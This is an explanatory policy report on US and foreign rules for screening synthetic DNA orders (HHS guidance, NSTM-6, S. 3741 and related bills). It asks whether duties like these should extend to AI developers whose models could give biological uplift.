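# Extending biosecurity duties from DNA synthesis providers to AI developers

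## What is DNA synthesis screening, and how does AI bear on it?

DNA synthesis means making DNA from a written specification rather than copying it from a living thing. A strand of DNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, called nucleotides and written A, C, G and T. A customer sends the sequence of letters to a company, called a provider, which makes the molecule and ships it. Many providers also sell RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA that some viruses use for their genes. Mehta and Hopkins report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) that most buyers are pharmaceutical companies, universities and contract laboratories, and that the United States accounts for 30 to 40 percent of purchases worldwide.

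In DNA synthesis screening, a provider checks what a customer has ordered, and who the customer is, before shipping the DNA. Scientists have published the genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses, so the worry is that someone who can order the right DNA may no longer need a sample from nature or a secure laboratory. How much this adds to the danger is disputed. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, report that some biosecurity specialists object that buying short pieces of DNA is only the first step of a complicated process, and that there are other ways to get a pathogen.

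### One order, from request to shipment

The fullest official account of DNA synthesis screening is *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The guidance is voluntary and recommends four tasks. In order screening, the provider checks the ordered sequence against sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA that official guidance links to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. In customer screening, the provider checks that buyers are who they say they are and have a legitimate use for the product. The provider should also report orders it cannot clear, and keep records.

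Suppose a university biologist needs a gene for an experiment. She pastes its sequence into a DNA synthesis provider's website and gives her name, institution, contact details and shipping address. The provider confirms her identity and checks whether she is on the government's consolidated list of people and organisations under export restrictions. It does this for every customer, whatever the order.

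The provider then runs the sequence through its screener, the software or outside service that does the comparing. HHS recommends a baseline method called "best match". The screener compares each 200-nucleotide stretch of the order with GenBank, a public database of genetic sequences, and finds the closest match. It also compares the proteins that the DNA could encode. If the closest match belongs to a pathogen or toxin on either of two federal control lists, the provider treats the stretch as a sequence of concern. One list covers agents that nobody may possess without government authorisation, and the other covers goods that need an export licence. The provider makes an exception if an unregulated organism has the same stretch, because dangerous microbes share genes with harmless ones and flagging those shared genes would delay many legitimate orders.

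If nothing matches, the provider makes the gene and ships it. If something matches, the provider has to find out whether the biologist has a legitimate use for this particular sequence before filling the order. In the first version of the guidance, in 2010, the U.S. Government called sequence screening "simply a trigger for further customer screening and decision-making". The biologist might send proof that her university has reviewed the experiment, or a grant number together with a list of publications. In a worked example in HHS's *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023), an order much like hers stays pending until the provider has received and reviewed such evidence. She can save time by declaring the sequence when she orders, which HHS encourages customers to do.

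Customers without an institution can also pass screening. In another HHS example, a hobbyist who wants to store digital data in DNA unknowingly orders a sequence of concern. The provider offers to fill the order without the flagged part. She replies with a research plan, several peer-reviewed articles and a newspaper clipping about her part in a biology event, and the provider fills the whole order. The procedure relies heavily on judgment, because no rule sets how many articles are enough.

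If the answers do not resolve the doubt, HHS advises the provider not to fill the order and to contact the weapons-of-mass-destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. Whatever the outcome, the provider should keep a record for at least three years, and for eight if that is not too burdensome. The record covers the customer, the sequence, the destination, every match, and the reason for filling or refusing the order. The eight-year figure comes from the 2010 guidance, which based it on the statute of limitations for possessing a biological agent without a peaceful justification.

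### Machines that bypass the provider

A laboratory can also buy a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA or RNA on the premises from a sequence the user enters. (HHS includes any such machine that its manufacturer sells for researchers' own use, even if it stands on the floor.) No provider receives an order, so no provider screens the sequence or the customer. The manufacturer is the only outside company that could check, and after delivery it may never learn what its customer makes.

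HHS therefore asks manufacturers to make checks like those a provider makes on each order. They should verify each buyer, sell only to customers who restrict the machine to legitimate users, and build in software that screens a sequence before synthesis starts. Some machines run only on chemicals from their own manufacturer, so the manufacturer can check the customer again at each reorder. In one HHS example, the manufacturer first checks a company facility when it reorders supplies, because the facility has run its machine since 2016, long before manufacturers made these checks.

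This is harder than checking parcels. When HHS published a draft of the guidance in 2022, many commenters agreed that it should cover these manufacturers, but several pointed out that a manufacturer would have to track each machine for its whole working life, and that HHS had not explained how.

### How the duties arose in the United States

American policy on the subject dates from 2002, when scientists announced the synthesis of poliovirus. Specialists had expected this, but Epstein and colleagues argue that it still changed the policy debate, because the scientists had used only sequence data and commercially available DNA, without starting from live virus.

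Some companies began screening DNA orders before the government acted. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech, one of the first to screen, agreed to test software that compared orders with the sequences of regulated agents. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that every provider screen every order, with a national clearinghouse to investigate matches. Two years later a reporter for *The Guardian*, using an invented company name and the address of a London house, bought a short fragment of a dangerous virus's genome, which scientists had helped choose to be as harmless as possible. Many companies turned out to have screened only some orders or none.

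The industry had its own reasons to act. In 2004 Congress had made the unauthorised synthesis of one virus a crime carrying 25 years to life, and the law was so broad that companies feared abetting a felony by filling an innocent order. Several also wanted sensible rules in place before a disaster led to worse ones. A first consortium, formed in 2006, relied on volunteers and faded. By 2009 there were two competing approaches. A group founded by German companies wanted human experts to examine the closest match to each order. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed automatically comparing orders with a ready-made list of worrying sequences, which they would keep updating. Their method was faster and cheaper but caught less, and they withdrew the proposal within months under criticism. That November the same two manufacturers and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis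 Consortium. Its members agreed to screen both sequences and customers, have an expert review every hit, refuse and report suspicious orders, and keep records for eight years, commitments that cover all four tasks of today's provider.

HHS followed in October 2010 with voluntary guidance for providers of double-stranded DNA, the usual form for whole genes. It declined requests to cover sequences beyond those of regulated agents, saying that nobody could yet determine objectively which others were dangerous. Some in the industry thought the guidance was weaker than the screening they already did. Compliance was nevertheless widespread by 2015, according to a J. Craig Venter Institute study cited by Epstein and colleagues. According to the same study, federally funded scientists made up a very large share of customers, so requiring them to buy only from providers that screened would give other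 providers a strong incentive to start. A federal advisory board had recommended a similar requirement in 2006.

The government did not use that leverage until 2024. It first revised its guidance in October 2023, when HHS extended its advice to all DNA and RNA and to nearly everyone who handles them, including resellers, research institutions and makers of benchtop synthesizers. HHS asked providers to shorten the stretch they compare from 200 nucleotides to 50 within three years. It also asked them to treat sequences known to cause harm as sequences of concern, even when they come from unregulated organisms, as soon as that became practical.

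Later the same month President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which was mainly about artificial intelligence. Under it the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2024) published the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening in April 2024 and revised it that September. The framework made much of the HHS advice a condition of federal funding. Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from companies that declared, publicly or to their customers and funders, that they followed the framework. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) estimates, in the absence of official figures, that federally funded bodies make up roughly three-quarters of the American customer base, so the condition has a wide reach.

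OSTP planned to apply the basic checks from 26 April 2025 and to add the 50-nucleotide comparison, the wider definition of a sequence of concern and built-in screening for benchtop machines on 13 October 2026. The plan was weak on proof of compliance because providers vouched for their own compliance, and the agencies supposed to write technical specifications and design stress tests had produced neither when President Trump rescinded the Biden order in January 2025.

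The framework lasted a few months longer than that order. In an executive order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, Trump told OSTP to "revise or replace" the framework within 90 days and to add penalties, up to the immediate loss of federal funding and five years' ineligibility for new grants. He also asked for a strategy to extend screening to research without federal funding. A quarter of American research on human pathogens falls into that category, according to an estimate in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026). Epstein and colleagues describe the framework as rescinded from 5 May, which goes further than the order's wording. They also report that academic researchers were unsure which guidelines still applied to them. The 90 days ended in August 2025 with no replacement, and the updated framework was still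 pending in March 2026, according to Mehta and Hopkins.

### Where AI comes in

Specialists disagree about how urgent screening is. Epstein and colleagues describe one camp that considers screening requirements largely performative, because universities and funders already oversee the laboratories that buy DNA. A second camp values the requirements mainly for keeping the industry healthy and protecting it from liability. A third fears that a malicious actor could use AI for instruction and design help to engineer a pandemic, and it wants screening everywhere.

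The third kind of concern led to the 2024 framework, which OSTP (2024) introduced as a way to manage the risks of AI while keeping its benefits for biology. The reasoning is that a digital design harms nobody until someone physically makes it. Mehta and Hopkins hold that AI now affects nearly every step in developing a biological weapon, from the first idea to acquiring materials, and that synthesis remains the main point for intercepting misuse. On this view, the answer to risks from AI is to check DNA more carefully, and AI developers (the organisations that train models and release them or offer access to them) need not do anything in particular.

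Whether that is enough depends partly on the kind of model. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many kinds of task, such as explaining a paper, planning a project or suggesting why an experiment failed. It might make up for a person's lack of training, so that more people could attempt something dangerous. A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as protein or gene sequences, and predicts or designs biological parts. It is more likely to help someone who already has the training, by proposing parts that do not exist in nature. Those parts might be harder for the provider's check to catch, because it relies largely on comparison with known sequences. Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI-generated designs could soon make list-based screening obsolete. The two kinds of model are not entirely separate, since a general-purpose model that can operate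 other software may be able to run a biological one.

The relevant measure here is uplift, the increase in what a person can do with an AI model over what the same person could do with other available resources. Suppose that 10 in 100 beginners finish a laboratory task with textbooks and a search engine, and 15 in 100 finish it when they also have a model. The uplift is five percentage points. If only 10 in 100 finished with the model, there would be no uplift on that task, even if all the model's answers were correct.

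One reason to expect little uplift is that much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and cannot easily write it down. Sceptics made this point about online sequences and cheap DNA long before chatbots existed. Epstein and colleagues nevertheless think that language models may substantially lower the expertise that misuse requires, and experiments measuring the effect have produced results that both sides can cite.

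If uplift is real, a developer might reduce it with model-level safeguards, which are measures applied to the model or to access to it, rather than checks on a physical product. For example, the developer can train the model to decline certain requests. It can also use managed access, which resembles customer screening because the developer gives a model or a feature only to users it has verified.

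Should organisations that build AI models with risky abilities have duties like those of companies that make DNA? The two cases are only partly alike. In 2010 the U.S. Government named two overriding responsibilities for a DNA provider: to know to whom it is distributing a product, and to know whether that product contains a sequence of concern. An AI developer's equivalent responsibilities would be to know who is using a model's riskier abilities and what those abilities are. But a provider examines one defined object for one named buyer before shipping it, whereas a developer receives open-ended questions from people who mostly have no interest in DNA. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to run, it never sees the questions at all.

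## What must DNA providers do now, and what would a general mandate add?

No federal law requires every American DNA provider to screen its orders, but providers will soon have a stronger commercial reason to do so. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) to replace the 2024 framework. The policy restricts which providers people and organisations that take federal money for life-science research may buy from. This affects providers indirectly, because these buyers are a large group of their customers, and providers that want to keep them will have to meet federal standards starting in July 2027.

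A general mandate would instead place the duty on the seller, regardless of who buys or who pays. A Senate bill would do this for the American market, and the European Commission has proposed something similar for the European Union.

### How the November policy works

The basic rule is that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from an "Adherent Supplier", according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions. The rule also covers subrecipients, such as a partner laboratory paid out of another university's grant. HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture, will keep a public list of these suppliers. Providers, machine manufacturers and outside vendors can meet the conditions alone or jointly, so a small provider should be able to rely on someone else's screening.

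Under the 2024 framework, providers declared their own compliance. The biggest change is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, will now verify screeners against standards it writes. It will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an assessment by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that wants Congress to go further. NIST will then red-team screeners and suppliers, testing their checks as an adversary might.

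A university biologist ordering a gene will find the first steps familiar. Her provider must verify who she is and, if the order is at least 50 nucleotides long, send it to a verified screener. The rules for flagged orders are different. The 2023 guidance advised a provider to contact the FBI when it could not resolve its doubts. Under the new policy, as NTI describes it, the screener reports flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the provider separately reports concerns that it cannot resolve. The authorities might therefore hear about an order that the biologist later explains satisfactorily. How much this matters in practice will depend on the timelines and procedures, which NIST has yet to standardise.

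The supplier must keep its records for at least eight years, which HHS had left optional. CITI Program notes that the records include customer interactions as well as screening results.

The rule for benchtop synthesizers is stricter than the one for parcels in one respect, because a machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. This partly answers the complaint about tracking a machine after its sale, since the check now happens at each use, provided the machine was built to require it.

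The stated penalties fall on the buyer. President Trump's order of May 2025 demanded these penalties, which go up to the loss of funding and a five-year ban, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. NTI adds that the False Claims Act, a statute against defrauding the government, also becomes relevant because compliance now affects whether the government pays. A university therefore has good reason to control purchasing centrally rather than leave it to each laboratory. For a provider with no federal funding of its own, the main threat is losing these customers.

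None of this applies yet. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes for its researchers, gives the dates set by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. NIH grantees have until 13 July 2027 to start buying DNA and RNA from Adherent Suppliers, and until 11 October 2027 to do the same for benchtop machines. Those dates are 250 and 340 days after the policy came out. Until the new policy is fully in place, NIH grantees must still follow the agency's earlier requirements, which come from the framework that Trump ordered replaced. According to Harvard's list, those requirements cover orders of 200 base pairs or more from April 2025 and of 50 or more from October 2026. (A base pair is one nucleotide and its partner on the opposite strand.)

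### Who is left out, and who pays NIST

Most published criticism accepts that the policy is an improvement. 王 (2026) collected the reactions of three American specialists in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a *China Science Daily* article based on reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some of its key wording vague.

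Esvelt's larger complaint was that the policy covers only researchers with federal funding. It encourages agencies and others to apply it to all synthetic nucleic acid orders, but NTI points out that it has no mechanism to enforce this. The policy therefore does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals.

How much this matters depends on whether providers also screen orders from their other customers. If federally funded bodies do make up most of the American customer base, a provider that serves them will need a screening system anyway, and might find it simpler to screen every order than to keep two procedures. Esvelt hopes that companies will do this. NTI agrees that they may, but notes that nothing requires it and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. According to the policy's preamble, responsible firms have had to compete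 against firms that skip safeguards.

Screening coverage also depends on whether one counts orders or companies. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), writing for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on DNA security, want more than 80 percent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop devices to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). A purchasing rule could bring most American orders under screening and still miss that target if many small companies sell only to private buyers. Monrad and colleagues call the policy a big step that does not address every open challenge.

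Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raised two more limits in the same *China Science Daily* article. The policy applies only in the United States, and its machine requirements cover only new benchtop synthesizers. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for the many machines already in laboratories. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers. Gronvall also considers screening only one measure among many, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural pandemics.

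The criticism about funding may prove the most immediate. Almost everything new in the policy depends on NIST, which has to write standards, verify screeners, maintain the list and run the tests in time for purchasing rules that begin next July. Yet NTI reports that these duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy told *Science* that NIST had much to do in little time and that its funding was uncertain. Without the money, suppliers may have few verified screeners to use by the deadline, and it is hard to see how a grantee could comply. Esvelt also expects a heavy load on universities' biosafety officers.

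The policy also may not last. The 2024 framework did not survive a change of president. NSTM-6 is also an executive policy, so a future administration can revise it without Congress's approval. It is due for review at least every four years.

### What the Senate bill would add

S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would create a duty that does not depend on grants. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it. Its central term is "covered provider", which means a person who does either of these things:

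- synthesizes synthetic nucleic acids and sells them to persons in the United States; or
- produces and distributes or sells equipment for synthesizing nucleic acids, including benchtop synthesizers, to persons in the United States. Resellers of such equipment count too.

In law, "person" includes a company. The definition depends on where the customers are, so it would cover a German company that ships DNA to Boston as a provider, but not an American company that sells only to customers abroad.

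Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to issue regulations requiring covered providers to screen orders against an official list of sequences of concern and to verify customers' identity and legitimacy. Commerce would write the list after consulting other agencies, industry and academics, and would need a fast procedure for adding sequences provisionally. The public could also submit suggestions. Providers would need to be able to send privacy-protected information about suspect orders to a shared mechanism for detecting patterns across companies. Commerce would have to review and update the regulations at least every two years.

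The bill has a fairly developed system for catching providers that do not comply. Auditors would check whether a provider had scrutinised its orders and customers properly. The audits would include adversarial tests at random intervals, so that a provider could not take special care only when it expected a test. A provider that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem, after which it could lose its certified status.

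The Attorney General could also sue. A court could order the violation to stop and award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company or other organisation. Both caps would rise each year with inflation. These sums would be serious for a small provider but minor for a large one. The text does not specify whether the cap applies to each unscreened order or to a whole course of conduct, which could greatly change the deterrent.

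Some provisions are meant to limit the burden. Commerce would have to let providers offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a record of legitimate use, and exempt clearly harmless sequences from customer screening. A provider with an ambiguous result could ask the government for help, an option no current rule offers in quite that form.

The bill would require anyone receiving federal funds to buy only from compliant providers, much as NSTM-6 does. But its damages apply only to breaches of the two screening requirements, so its main penalties fall on the seller, while NSTM-6's fall on the buyer.

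S. 3741 is broader than NSTM-6 but less specific in several places. It sets no minimum length for the sequences that providers must check and no number of years for keeping records. It also does not explicitly require benchtop machines to refuse unauthorised jobs or screeners to report to the FBI. Commerce could fill in these details, possibly by borrowing from NIST's current work. The bill would replace existing voluntary federal guidelines on screening, which clearly include the 2023 HHS guidance. Its effect on NSTM-6 is less clear, because grant recipients must meet the conditions attached to their grants, but nobody has to accept a grant.

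The bill's findings describe screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader biosecurity strategy. The bill would also have the White House science office assess the scattered federal authorities within 90 days of enactment and plan how to streamline them. NIST would set up a "sandbox" for testing new biosecurity tools and forms of oversight.

### The other American bills

The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197, whose official purpose is to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". It was introduced on 31 August 2026 and referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *H.R. 10197*. NTI sees strengths in both H.R. 10197 and S. 3741, and wants their sponsors to combine them. It wants the combined bill to cover every provider, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, including their sales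 to foreign customers, and to have NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation for the whole domestic market, and leaders of such companies signed the June 2026 open letter presented in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

H.R. 3029, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), has advanced further by proposing less. It would direct NIST to research ways to test screening, protect databases of sequences of concern and assess whether providers conform to standards. NIST would also convene companies, universities, non-profit organisations and customers to agree on priorities and best practices, and would report to Congress within 18 months of their first meeting. The bill would not require providers to follow the results. The House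 Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* presents this as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation".

That makes H.R. 3029 a poor substitute for a mandate, but it bears directly on the complaint about NIST's funding. It would authorise $5 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2031. However, the money would come out of sums already authorised for NIST's laboratories, and authorisation only permits Congress to provide the money later in a separate spending law. Still, NSTM-6 and S. 3741 both need the bill's standards and test methods. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, cites both S. 3741 and H.R. 3029 as signs of unusual agreement between the parties.

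The House passed H.R. 3029 on 20 July 2026, and BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* shows it crossing to the Senate the next day. Neither S. 3741 nor H.R. 10197 had become law when NTI wrote on 12 November. All three bills will lapse unless they pass both chambers before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the 120th Congress, and the House would have to pass H.R. 3029 again. NTI already assumes the wider mandate will need reintroducing, since it is aiming for enactment early in the new Congress.

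States can also act, as California did with AB 1963, which, like NSTM-6, works through purchasing. The University of California's *Guidance on Purchasing Gene Synthesis Equipment or Products* explains how the university's researchers can comply. A more recent California bill on the subject, AB 1864, is not affected by the end of the federal Congress. S. 3741 contains no clause overriding state law, so a provider could face state duties as well as federal ones.

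### Europe, the United Kingdom and New Zealand

The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025. Most of the proposal aims to help the biotechnology industry, but its biosecurity rules would legally require sellers of synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers to screen. It resembles S. 3741 more than NSTM-6 because the duties would apply to sales in the EU market regardless of how the buyer is funded. The European Parliament and member state governments must agree on a text before it binds anyone.

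The United Kingdom relies on guidance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) publishes the *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, which addresses deliberate and accidental misuse while "enabling and championing legitimate use". Like the HHS guidance, it describes good practice for providers and customers but does not make it an offence not to follow it. Mehta and Hopkins list New Zealand, along with the UK and the EU, as having a parallel initiative.

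Mehta and Hopkins think that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because many foreign providers will want to keep selling in the large American market and may adopt American standards to do so. They therefore recommend using federal procurement and aligning American rules with International Organization for Standardization standards, so that providers need not build a different system for each market. Their argument is weaker for foreign companies that sell only in their own countries. These companies have no American sales to lose, and only their own governments can require them to screen.

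### One order, three buyers

Suppose three customers order the same gene from the same American provider, which also sells to many other American customers. The gene is 900 nucleotides long, and part of it matches a sequence of concern. The first customer is a university laboratory with an NIH grant, the second is a start-up in the same city funded entirely by private investors, and the third is a company in the EU with no American funding. All three have a legitimate use for the gene.

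| Regime | University with an NIH grant | Privately funded start-up | Buyer in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in December 2026 | Must follow NIH's earlier rules, which rely on providers' own declarations | No duty to screen; HHS recommends it | No American duty to screen; HHS recommends it |
| NSTM-6, from 13 July 2027 | Must buy from an Adherent Supplier, which uses a verified screener | Provider may screen, but need not | Provider may screen, but need not |
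| S. 3741, if enacted | Provider must screen; faster review possible | Provider must screen | Probably screened, because the provider also sells to Americans |
| H.R. 3029, if enacted | No new duty | No new duty | No new duty |
| EU Biotech Act, if adopted as proposed | No change | No change | Seller must screen |

The effect of a general mandate is clearest for the start-up. It orders the same gene as the university, and any risk is the same, but NSTM-6 requires only the university to use a listed supplier. The provider may still run the same checks on the start-up's order if it treats all customers alike. HHS's voluntary guidance recommends these checks, though CITI Program expects NSTM-6 to supersede the relevant portions once the policy takes full effect. S. 3741 would require the provider to check both orders. The start-up might wait longer for its gene, because the bill's faster route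 is for institutional customers with a demonstrated record, which a new company may lack.

It is less certain whether S. 3741 would cover the EU buyer's order. The provider in the example is a covered provider because it sells to Americans, and the bill does not expressly limit its screening requirements to American orders. Read literally, the requirements would cover the European order too, though Commerce could write the regulations more narrowly. If the buyer went to a European provider with no American customers, S. 3741 would not apply, and the Biotech Act would be the relevant measure.

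A mandate would change less for the university, which would already be buying from a listed supplier. But it would give the university some protection against a new president changing the policy, because repealing a statute takes an act of Congress.

### Why none of this reaches AI developers

An AI developer is not a covered provider under S. 3741. A company that trains a model and sells access to it neither synthesizes nucleic acids nor produces or sells "equipment for synthesizing nucleic acids", so it meets neither half of the definition. A biological AI model may propose a sequence, but the duty falls on whoever sells the molecule or the machine that makes it. The bill's screening requirements bind only covered providers, and the Attorney General can sue only for a breach of those requirements.

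The sponsors clearly had computer-aided design in mind. Their findings mention the growing "ability to design novel nucleic acid sequences" as a source of risk, and the bill would have NIST research and build prototype models, for government use, that predict what a sequence does and so help keep the list of concern up to date. The bill places no duties on companies that make design models. H.R. 3029 names artificial intelligence among the risks that NIST's voluntary standards should consider, but it also places no duties on developers. NSTM-6 regulates what federally funded researchers buy.

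An AI company could still come under these rules for some other reason. If it sold DNA or synthesis machines to Americans, S. 3741 would treat it like any other seller. If it took federal life-science funding and ordered DNA for its own experiments, it would have to use an approved supplier. Neither requirement would make it assess its model, restrict who uses the model or decline requests made to it.

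## Why might checking orders and customers not be enough?

A rule about selling DNA can act only on what a seller sees. People who also want duties for AI developers think that this leaves too much out. Assembled from several authors, their argument has four premises:

1. Some of AI's help comes before any order, or without one, so a provider never sees it. This is the first worry in CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from a Washington think tank, and in the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard.
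2. AI-designed sequences make comparison with known threats less reliable. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, argues this as the head of a DNA provider. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), agrees.
3. Screening does not cover every provider. Gammack, the Belfer Center and NTI all stress this.
4. A developer can observe and act at a point that no provider can reach. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, rely on this idea when they divide responsibility among developers, providers and others.

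On this argument, both AI developers and DNA synthesis providers need a duty. The Belfer Center fully agrees and wants enforced safeguards on the most capable models as well as universal screening. CSIS calls model safeguards and synthesis oversight "two critical choke points", although none of its three recommendations would bind developers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) takes a milder position, welcoming voluntary measures by AI companies and DNA providers but saying they do not replace federal guidance.

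By 2024, some developers of biological AI models had already promised to test for dangerous abilities before release and to buy DNA only from providers that screen. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) called those promises "necessary but insufficient".

### Help that involves no order

DNA synthesis providers would not see the advice a chatbot gives, just as they never saw the advice of human experts in earlier biological weapons efforts. A chatbot can help much as a knowledgeable colleague would. The Belfer Center mentions searching the literature, reasoning through protocols and troubleshooting, and considers this kind of help the most immediate risk. CSIS notes that the American biological weapons programme of the Second World War employed around 4,500 people. In the 1990s, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had fewer than two dozen technical members and managed many of the steps, although its biological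 attacks failed. CSIS worries that AI will reduce the number of experts needed even further.

The premise is therefore accurate, but whether it matters depends on what the person does next. If they must eventually order DNA, the provider still has a chance to stop them, however much help they had earlier. Early help is a problem for screening if it brings more people to the point of ordering, or if it supports a route that needs no synthetic DNA. Some specialists object that there are other ways to get a pathogen. If they are right, that is a reason to consider safeguards on models, since a model might give advice about those ways too.

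If more people try to order something dangerous, more of them will get through, even if screening works as well as before. Suppose 20 people try to place such an order to cause harm, and screening stops 95 percent of them, so one gets through. If AI helps another 20 people reach the point of ordering, two get through. If safeguards on AI models stopped half of the 40 before they ordered anything, only one would get through.

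These numbers are invented, and the last step assumes that screening would catch the same share of the people who remained. It might catch a smaller share, because those who get past one check may be the most capable of getting past the other. Still, the example roughly shows what Steph Guerra means by a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches". Guerra led a study at RAND, a research organisation, that proposed nine such measures, and described the study to Axios for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

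It is uncertain how many people AI would bring to that point. Chan and colleagues conclude that models have so far helped more with digital tasks than with laboratory work.

### What better screening could fix

Companies have updated their screening tools to cope better with AI-designed sequences. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) found that the updated tools performed better but that new approaches were still urgently needed.

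The obvious remedy is for screeners and providers to improve screening. Gammack wants screening to predict what a sequence would do, as well as what it resembles. CSIS wants the government to plan a standard, AI-assisted screening system. Neither change requires anything from AI developers. CSIS also fears that a future model will design a dangerous organism that isn't on any official list. This is still a forecast, and according to Chan and colleagues, no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with experiments to confirm the result.

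An even more direct remedy for incomplete coverage is to require providers to check orders and customers. Gammack calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system" and asks Congress for a mandate with audits and real penalties, which S. 3741 would provide for sales to Americans. Until something like it passes, safeguards on models might partly make up for providers that do not check. They might still be useful afterwards against sellers abroad and older benchtop machines. But anyone concerned only with coverage should want the provider mandate first, and would have much less reason to regulate models if it worked.

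### What a developer can see

No improvement in screening would let a synthesis provider see what an AI developer can see. Chan and colleagues assign a control point to each of eight kinds of actor, from AI developers to public-health agencies. Developers control the training data, the model's parameters and, for language models, what the model refuses to do, while synthesis companies control the point at which someone orders a sequence.

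There is some evidence that AI developers can spot suspicious requests before a DNA synthesis provider sees anything. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model, Claude, for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases don't show how many others the company missed, or whether any of these users could have carried out what they asked about.

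A developer might also be better placed than a DNA provider to judge intent. Edward You represented the FBI when officials were preparing the 2010 guidance for DNA providers. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he recalls that the officials wanted to know what people were ordering and why. They made lists and screens for the first question but did much less about the second. A long series of questions to a chatbot may show more about a person's purpose than an order form does. It may also mislead, since a novelist, a student and a vaccine researcher can all ask alarming questions for good reasons.

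The premise is harder to apply to biological AI models, most of which work on sequences or structures rather than requests in ordinary language. Chan and colleagues explain that such a model cannot recognize what the user intends or decline a request as a chatbot can. Its developer has to use other safeguards, such as leaving some data out of training, checking the model's outputs or limiting who can use it.

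The developer could also make the provider's job easier. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a proof of concept from Google DeepMind that marks AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. The mark is meant to give DNA providers more confidence about what they are making. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) includes another joint measure, checking metadata or audit logs before synthesis. Both measures require the developer to act before the order arrives.

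Much of this is possible only while the developer still controls the model. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* cites an investigation by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that classed 13 biological tools as high-risk, eight of which were open-source. With open-source tools, the developer's last good chance to act is before release, when it can still test the model and decide whether to publish it.

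### The case for control at the physical step

A critic can accept much of this and still want the law to focus on DNA synthesis. A digital design harms nobody until someone makes it, so a check on synthesis applies whether the design came from a carefully guarded model, a model with no safeguards, or a skilled biologist working without AI.

Screening DNA orders also involves fewer organisations than checking AI models would. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security reports that more than 30 leading DNA providers, most of them American, have committed to screening, though this figure does not cover the whole market. Inspectors could plausibly visit every large seller of DNA, but they would probably find it much harder to keep up with every biological model.

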